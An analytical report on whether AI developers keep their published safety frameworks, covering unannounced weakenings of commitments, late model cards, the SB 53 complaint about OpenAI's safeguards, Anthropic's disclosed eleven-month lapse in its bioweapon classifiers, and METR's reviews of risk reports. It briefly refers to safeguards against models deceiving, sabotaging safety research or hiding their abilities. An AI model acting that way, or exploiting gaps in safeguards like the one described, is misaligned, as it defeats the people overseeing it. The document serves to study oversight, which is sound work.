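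AI developers can rehearse emergencies more than the planners Clarke studied could. An oil company can't spill 200,000 barrels to test its booms, but a developer can put a model through the same simulated emergency thousands of times. This helps only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside it.

Many staff at AI developers care about the purpose of their risk documents. This makes it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, because someone may object or resign. But Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* also lists committed insiders among the causes of means–ends decoupling.

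Even where all the conditions hold, companies can respond differently. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) compares two food companies that faced similar pressure and could both have hidden a failure to carry out their social responsibility policies. One neglected its policies, while the other carried them out because its managers thought that the trust of suppliers, communities and recruits was good for business. An AI company that sells to banks and hospitals might see safety work the same way.

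### What ethics staff at technology companies reported

Researchers were already applying the idea of decoupling to technology companies when the first safety frameworks appeared. They studied people who worked on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which then mostly meant issues like fairness, privacy and transparency in ordinary products.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Colleagues were usually friendly to ethics staff, but product managers worked to launch dates, and recommendations that would delay a launch tended to be rejected. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable figure for harm they had prevented. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three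 months. The researchers also asked ten product managers at big technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get those 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or other privacy concerns. It is hard to say which way this biased the results, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while those with the most to tell may have been the most afraid to.

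For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 such staff at eight companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had by then set up fixed release procedures, required documents and shared measuring tools. Even so, staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over getting the product changed. One scientist had three months to work on a major product before its launch, at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

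This resembles means–ends decoupling, because the company followed its procedure but the findings had little effect on the product. However, several interviewees thought product managers should have the final say, because they also have to weigh cost and usefulness. A company that overrules a warning may still have considered it properly.

Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies typically describe a few enthusiasts improvising. Since 2023, researchers have more often described specialist jobs, routine tests and internal audits. More than 120 of the papers report that companies gave this work lower priority than building and selling AI. Deng and colleagues warn that the new procedures could become "symbolic compliance" and compare them to the personnel procedures Edelman studied.

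The review can't show how often that happens. Of its studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what staff say about their own companies. Few of the studies dealt with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The older findings are only a rough guide to those companies. For example, a team that checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon may have more power to delay a launch than a team that measures bias in an advertising system.

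### Predictions that the record could contradict

The table gives one or two predictions from each account, along with what an outsider would have to find to count against them.

| Account | Prediction about AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Frameworks look alike while testing and safeguards vary, and the costliest commitments have the vaguest wording | Companies with similar frameworks treat similar models alike, or state exact conditions for stopping and then follow them |
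| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Companies announce new commitments prominently and drop old ones quietly | Announcements list removals as plainly as additions |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff carry out the promised procedures, but companies seldom test whether these reduce the danger | Companies often skip the procedures, or regularly test their safeguards and replace those that fail |
| Fantasy documents | Companies give the firmest assurances about the dangers people have least experience of | Stated confidence falls as the evidence gets thinner |
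| Audit society | Developers choose tests that produce a score or a record over more informative ones that need judgement | Open-ended investigations by experts count for as much in decisions as scored tests |
| Safety clutter | Documents and required steps pile up, and companies seldom remove any | Companies regularly drop tests and reports that proved useless, and say why |
| Legal endogeneity | Regulators and courts adopt the companies' own terms and treat having a framework as evidence of care | Regulators set their own thresholds, or penalize a company that followed a poor framework |

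Similar frameworks would be weak evidence for these theories, because METR's original proposal and California's list of topics both push companies toward the same format. It would be stronger evidence if companies with nearly identical frameworks responded very differently to the same test result.

Clarke's prediction applies only to some kinds of confidence. A developer can reasonably be sure that a weak model could not take over a power grid. It would support the prediction if a developer were equally sure that its safeguards would hold against a model that could, even though nobody had ever dealt with such a model.

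Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that companies will quietly drop commitments, while the research on safety clutter implies that they will rarely drop anything. Both could be right if companies abandon the promises that might prevent a launch and keep the paperwork that takes only staff time. The documents would then grow longer as the companies promised less, so anyone checking would need to count pages and commitments separately.

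Edelman's prediction partly came true when California's legislators based their law on the companies' existing frameworks, so only what regulators and courts do next can test it fairly. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions a standard assumption in research on decoupling, that policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If some legislators mainly wanted to be seen to act, they may have intended a law that companies can satisfy with documents, and the companies need not have changed its meaning.

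### Other explanations for the same signs

The record could match the table for reasons that have little to do with ceremony. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, compared NASA managers' actions with the agency's own rules and found that they had broken none, though most people had come to believe that the managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly broken the rules on reporting safety concerns and ignored their engineers' advice. One of her explanations for the disaster is structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what goes on in other parts of it.

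The shuttle had 60 million parts. Small teams judged the risk of each component, and senior reviewers questioned the teams aggressively before every launch. But the reviewers could challenge only what the teams presented. The booster rocket team had found damage after earlier flights, explained each case separately and classed the risk as acceptable.

The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold forecast by telephone. The contractor's engineers had advised against launching. Their managers left the line to talk privately, overruled them and came back recommending a launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear connection. The booster team had never drawn that chart. NASA lost another shuttle,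 Columbia, in 2003, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how structural secrecy made matters worse there too.

An AI developer's risk report could go wrong in the same way even if no one treated it as a ceremony. Suppose the staff who run the tests write that they found no sign of sabotage but had only four days to look. Someone shortens this to "no sign of sabotage" for a summary, and the executive who approves the report reads only the summary. Drafts and emails could help show whether the cause was structural secrecy or ceremony. Under structural secrecy, the warning never reaches the executive, who is surprised to hear of it later. In a ceremonial process, the executive has a fair idea that the tests were short and doesn't ask.

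Crilly and colleagues found some evidence that outsiders could also use to tell deliberate decoupling from accidental decoupling. At all three companies that were faking compliance, the social responsibility unit belonged to the communications or corporate relations department. At the three that were muddling through, business or regional units largely interpreted the policy for themselves. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even its headquarters didn't know enough about conditions there. For an AI developer, it would similarly help to know whether the safety team reports to the people who run publicity or to those who decide on launches.

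Vague wording can come from honest ignorance. When the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. If ignorance is the cause, developers' wording should become more precise as research advances, and it should be about equally vague on risks that are equally poorly understood. If a company is precise about distant dangers but vague about the threshold its next model may cross, it is probably being vague to avoid being bound by a clear commitment.

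Companies may also be slow to carry out a policy they sincerely mean to follow. According to *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, organizations typically make corporate responsibility standards part of their routines well after endorsing them. A bank in Crilly and colleagues' study adopted its policy only in 2004 and had a mediocre record when they interviewed its managers soon afterwards, but later data suggested it was catching up. AI developers' frameworks are recent, so some of the gaps between policy and practice may close.

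A company that is learning should tighten some commitments and loosen others, and be able to say what experience led to each change. If it repeatedly loosened commitments just before a new model would have triggered them, learning would be a poor explanation for the changes.

Ordinary commercial incentives might produce the same signs even if nobody cared about legitimacy. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much harm to prevent. Its customer monitors the system after buying it but finds it costly to switch to another. The vendor may then meet only the standard the customer can check, so it prevents less harm than would be best for society. In the model, measures that can counter this include independent audits, easier switching, incident reporting and liability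 for the harm itself.

The model deals with harm to customers and the public after a sale, so it fits a single unprecedented catastrophe less well. But it suggests a test that can be run once the Illinois audits begin. If Burnat and Davidson are right, developers should respond by improving their safeguards, whereas Power's theory mostly predicts that they will improve their records.

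## Whether AI developers keep to their published safety frameworks

To check whether a company kept its promises, an outsider first has to find out what it promised. Developers revise their safety frameworks often, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023. Any company could remove a commitment it would have broken and then comply fully with its current version.

Zhu's *Silent Revision* measures how the promises in published safety frameworks change and how much of the change the companies disclose. It covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 texts in all. Nine times, a company replaced the file without changing its version label, so two people with the same labeled version could have been reading different texts.

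### How Zhu counted the changes

Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version of their safety frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements in which a company binds itself to do something, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu classified each commitment in the older text as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document or removed, and counted those that appeared only in the newer text as additions.

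Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered what the commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. The next version changed this to at least every twelve months, which Zhu coded as a weakening.

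Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of the change. Meta's changelog records that the company's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded this weakening as announced. Microsoft's changelog includes "adjusting the update cadence" but not whether updates became more or less frequent, so Zhu coded that change as partially announced. Zhu coded a change as silent if the account did not point to it at all. For example, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its framework leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the changelog's twelve items covers this.

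The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number partially announced, then:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It did not announce 27 of them (31 percent) and only partly announced another 31, so 58 (67 percent) were not fully announced.

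### What the companies left out

xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64 percent and a lenient rate of 30 percent. For about a third of the changes, then, the company named the general area and left readers to find the change themselves.

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

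Developers have removed the numbers from several thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the "2x" and the dates, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and later replaced this with a general statement about acceptable risk. The MASK limit was very lenient, but outsiders could check whether a model met it.

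In its account of version 3.0, which runs to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic explained why it gave up its promise to pause on its own. It did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's prose summaries of that revision did not identify two of them.

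The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they provide no evidence that its requirement to justify changes has made companies' accounts more complete.

### Decoupling or structural secrecy

Zhu uses two of the theories to explain the results. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch, could account for the unevenness. People who write a changelog describe the revision as they planned it, theme by theme, and overlook individual commitments that changed along the way. But they should overlook strengthened commitments about as often as weakened ones. Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, and Brunsson's organized hypocrisy, predict that an organization will say less about what it loosens than about what it adds, so Zhu reads the difference between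 70 and 52 percent as a sign of decoupling. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid anything, since the people who write a changelog may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than these two figures suggest. On the lenient reading, companies were silent about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. They mentioned the area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less willing to say which way the commitment had moved, as in "adjusting the update cadence." This vagueness is milder than dropping promises in secret, and it could come from ordinary embarrassment.

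The coding has limits too. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Anthropic's two strict rates, 56 and 67 percent, are close to the average, so there is no obvious favouritism. But no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The strict rate is therefore more robust, though it drops to 49 percent if each section of a framework counts as one unit.

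A weaker promise is not always worse. Dropping a useless test is coded the same way as dropping a useful one. Anthropic said it was replacing commitments it could not realistically keep alone with ones that were difficult but achievable, and Clarke would presumably prefer a modest promise to a fantasy. But if companies were mainly learning from experience, one would expect them to tighten their commitments more often than they have. Still, Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it loosened in the revision Zhu traced, and Google DeepMind strengthened ten and loosened six in its latest revision.

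### Whether weaker promises count against the clutter theory

Frequent weakening is consistent with the prediction that companies rarely remove anything from their safety documents, because a weakened commitment stays in the document. In the eight revisions with an account, companies weakened 148 commitments, removed 31, moved 8 elsewhere and added 151. The older versions contained 361 commitments, so the frameworks grew by nearly a third while many existing promises became looser. Microsoft, for example, made its six-monthly discussion yearly rather than removing it.

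This is consistent with companies keeping the paperwork and relaxing the parts that might constrain them. However, Meta's revision accounts for 57 of the additions, and Naver's additions are overcounted because only a summary of its first version is public. The count also doesn't measure whether the new commitments are useful. A commitment to test models before using them internally might be the most valuable sentence in a framework, while one to hold an annual discussion might achieve nothing. Telling them apart would require evidence about what staff do.

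### Scores on public promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on eight commitments by looking for public evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

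A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but the company may still protect its models. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in detail. A company could also raise its score by publishing more, without changing anything else. Anthropic (2026), for example, maintains a web page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and a similar page could raise another company's score. Power's argument applies here because the researchers could check only what left a public record.

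The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, at least in part. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among the signatories still missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, and some of the twelve companies on the list had published late. xAI published a draft in time for the summit and said it would finish the document within three months, but it released the final version in August.

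Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They assessed what the frameworks promise, whereas Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies kept those promises. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, since one that promises very little can easily keep every promise.

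### Reports that came late or not at all

A company's safety report on a new model is most useful on the day the company releases the model. In 2025, three leading developers released important models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available, although people were already using it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

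OpenAI released its deep research tool to paying customers in early February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so did not need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Before then, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

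None of these cases shows that a company skipped its tests. The replies from Google and OpenAI suggest that the dispute was partly about definitions, since each company decided for itself whether a model was "experimental" or "frontier". Each reply is defensible on its own. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and there is a case for writing full reports only on models that advance the state of the art. But a company that wants to launch a model is a poor judge of whether the launch needs a report, and outsiders cannot easily overrule it. These gaps came to light quickly because anyone can see that a report is missing, whereas it is much harder to notice that a safeguard described in a report was never switched on.

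### The complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported an early test of SB 53's rule that developers must follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its framework in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

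OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

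Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

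OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. The substitute tests may have justified that conclusion, but a cautious reading of the framework would have meant adding safeguards in both cases.

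OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy before the launch, since SB 53 allows revisions. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company choose its own plan and be honest about it. But a company that knew it was about to break its framework would probably have edited the text first, so OpenAI may sincerely have read the sentence as it says it did.

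The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. If a court ever decides such a case, much will depend on who gets to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. Accepting the company's own reading would take Edelman's theory a step further, because the company would both write the rule and decide afterwards what it had meant.

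### Eleven months without a filter

The clearest known gap between a developer's published safeguards and its practice became public because the developer reported it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that safeguards against biological weapons had been missing for one large group of users for about eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the disclosure.

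The safeguards are classifiers, programs that watch a conversation and block it if the model seems to be helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers to produce training data. Someone had marked this traffic with a setting meant for internal use, which turned off the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Before the gap was closed in April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had exchanged about 133 million messages with the models through these platforms.

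Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. According to the report, someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

To check for misuse, Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations, since staff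 read only 92.

Anthropic's first risk report came out in February 2026, while the gap was open, and rated the risk "very low". In the August report, Anthropic changed that rating to "low" and admitted that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist.

One can read this episode as the kind of failure that critics of risk documents describe. The February report assured the public about a safeguard that was off for 50,000 people. This did not require cynicism. Whoever applied the setting may not have known that it disabled the classifiers, and the staff who prepared the report may not have known about the setting, which would be structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense. Logging in as a contractor and asking a plainly forbidden question about a pathogen would have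 exposed the gap. The developer evidently relied on the existence of the classifier and did not test every route to the model.

However, Anthropic published the fault and then lowered its own earlier grade. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid looking for such evidence and to keep quiet about any they found. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. The post considered the report moderately good news, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

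That assumption is hard to test. A company that had found five faults could publish the three least damaging and look candid. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to correct the "very low" rating, because leaving it in place after April might have come close to the kind of misleading statement that SB 53 forbids. But it could have done so in one sentence, without the figures on contractors, vendors and messages. The amount of embarrassing detail is decent evidence that this part of the report was not written for show.

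Readers can't conclude that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than its competitors', because no rival has published anything comparable about its own, according to The Next Web. Other developers also use contractors to rate their models, and their safeguards may have the same faults, or none. If readers punish only the company that reports a fault, the others will learn not to report theirs.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

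The thousands of researchers and hobbyists who try to get past Claude's safeguards could not have discovered the gap, because they use the public product, where the classifiers were running. The contractors could have noticed that the model answered questions it should have refused, but they had no particular reason to think this was a mistake.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an imbalance of information between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everybody else. Those who know less include customers, governments and rival companies, but also the company's own senior managers, its board and most of its staff. At Anthropic, the managers who approved the February report seem to have been as uninformed as the public.

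Outside reviewers often see only what the company has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find flaws in its argument, but they cannot discover that a safeguard is off if the company believes it is on. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

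Politicians who question AI developers also depend on what the developers tell them. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic in September 2026 about separate incidents in its cybersecurity tests. By the company's account, the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In the letter, Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

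### Compliance reviews by an outside body

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers hire an independent body to check whether they follow their own frameworks. This compliance review would differ from an adequacy review, which asks whether a framework is good enough to control the danger.

They expect such reviews to improve compliance partly because people work more carefully when they know someone will check. Staff may also tell an outsider about problems they have not raised with their managers. The reviews could also reassure competitors, which matters because Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what other developers have released. A company that suspects its competitors of cutting corners has an excuse to do the same.

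The most basic version of the proposed review would be cheap. One of the large accounting firms would compare the company's public documents and organization charts with its written framework, without delaying the company's plans. The company would then announce that a review had taken place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts would interview staff and examine monitoring systems and code. They would repeat the review every year, publish a summary, and give detailed results to bodies such as governments. The company would delay some of its plans until it complied in the key areas.

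The thorough reviewers would first translate the framework into specific controls. For example, a promise to block help with biological weapons could become a requirement that every route to the model passes through the classifier. Someone would then have to list the routes and test each one. That might well have exposed Anthropic's gap, but the basic review would not have, because the classifiers were in place according to the documents. Interviews alone would probably have failed too, since the staff who knew about the safeguards believed the safeguards worked.

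A thorough review has risks. The reviewers would learn a good deal about the company's security, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a flaw during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Staff may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and a mistaken pass could give everyone false confidence. Homewood and colleagues think that ordinary auditing precautions, such as logging which files a reviewer opens, can reduce these risks, as they do in banking. Cost could be a larger obstacle for small developers.

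As of May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. A company that pays for a review also chooses how thorough it is, which creates an obvious temptation to buy the cheapest one and advertise it. The audits that Illinois will require leave companies less room for this, though they too are compliance checks.

Any such reviewer also needs to know which promises to check. Zhu notes that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline. Suppose a framework promised independent security audits in January and the company removed the promise in June without saying so. A reviewer in July would find full compliance. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The European Commission's AI Office could start without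 a new law, because signatories of the Code of Practice already have to send it every update.

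## Whether AI risk reports support their conclusions

A compliance review does not determine whether the evidence in a risk report supports its conclusion. Since 2025, METR has examined that question for several of Anthropic's reports, with access to nonpublic material.

The longest dispute concerns automated research. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help build the next one faster, and models might gain dangerous abilities before developers or governments were ready. The same skills could speed up weapons research.

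### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any important field, and that a model that can't do this poses little risk of this kind. It looked mainly at AI research, the field its staff understand best, and treated that as an early warning for other fields.

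Developers usually measure a model's research ability by giving it tasks with checkable answers. By early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of these tests that the scores were no longer informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

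Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

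METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think anyone had pressed the five people hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so any changes were likely to make the results more reassuring.

The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have ticked that box. Anthropic could then have reported a unanimous result even though its staff thought the model had a good chance of reaching the threshold by early summer. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any figure.

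The sample was small too. If one in ten of the staff who knew the model well thought it could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19 percent of the time. METR treated the sample size and the survey's wording as minor issues. In the key table, staff were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have hinted at the expected answer.

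METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The trial suggests that staff impressions can be badly wrong, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers overrated AI.

*wunan's Shortform* quotes a similar, earlier complaint about an Anthropic system card, made by Hjalmar Wijk of METR in a November 2025 thread. The model scored close to the ceiling on nearly all the card's tests of AI research ability, and heavy users reported that AI had doubled their output. Wijk suspected that the users were exaggerating, but wrote that the card contained very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration soon.

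### Speeding up research without replacing researchers

METR's objection to Anthropic's reasoning was more serious than its complaints about the survey. Anthropic had argued that a model that can't fully automate research poses little risk. METR objected that a model might speed research up enormously while people still do part of the work, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans choose the direction.

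Suppose researchers spend 10 days of a 100-day project deciding what to try and 90 carrying it out. If AI cuts the 90 days to 9, the project takes 19 days, more than five times as fast. Yet every employee could truthfully answer that the model can't replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's staff could therefore have followed their method exactly and missed the danger the report was about.

METR also found a gap in the early-warning argument. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other risky fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

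Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

A weak argument for a true conclusion is dangerous mainly because people may reuse it after the conclusion has become false. The survey was better than the purely blind assurance that Rae and Alexander described, because a much stronger model would presumably have worried more than five people. But because the lowest answer was "<50%", the danger could have grown a great deal before the result changed.

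### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two finished reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the first. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Publishing both reviews lets readers see which faults the company corrected only after an outsider pointed them out.

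The expected correction was to clarify that one employee had never directly answered the survey question. Because of it, METR withdrew one significant issue and one minor issue. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning about acceleration, which Anthropic could not have resolved by rewording a sentence.

By August, Anthropic had a new threshold for automated AI research and was reporting how much AI had sped up its work. The change addresses METR's objection about partial automation, though the company may have made it for its own reasons.

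### Just under a factor of two

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and internal systems. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", and rated the risk from automated research as low. The ai.rud.is blogger, who read all 186 pages for the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), thought Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best tests had reached their ceiling.

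METR read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

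Both phrases are accurate, but a reader of the public version would probably think the company was some way short of its threshold, whereas a reader of the private one would see that the company might already have crossed it. Zhu found a similar habit in developers' changelogs, which often named the subject of a change but left out its direction.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

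On the same day, METR released its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

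Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

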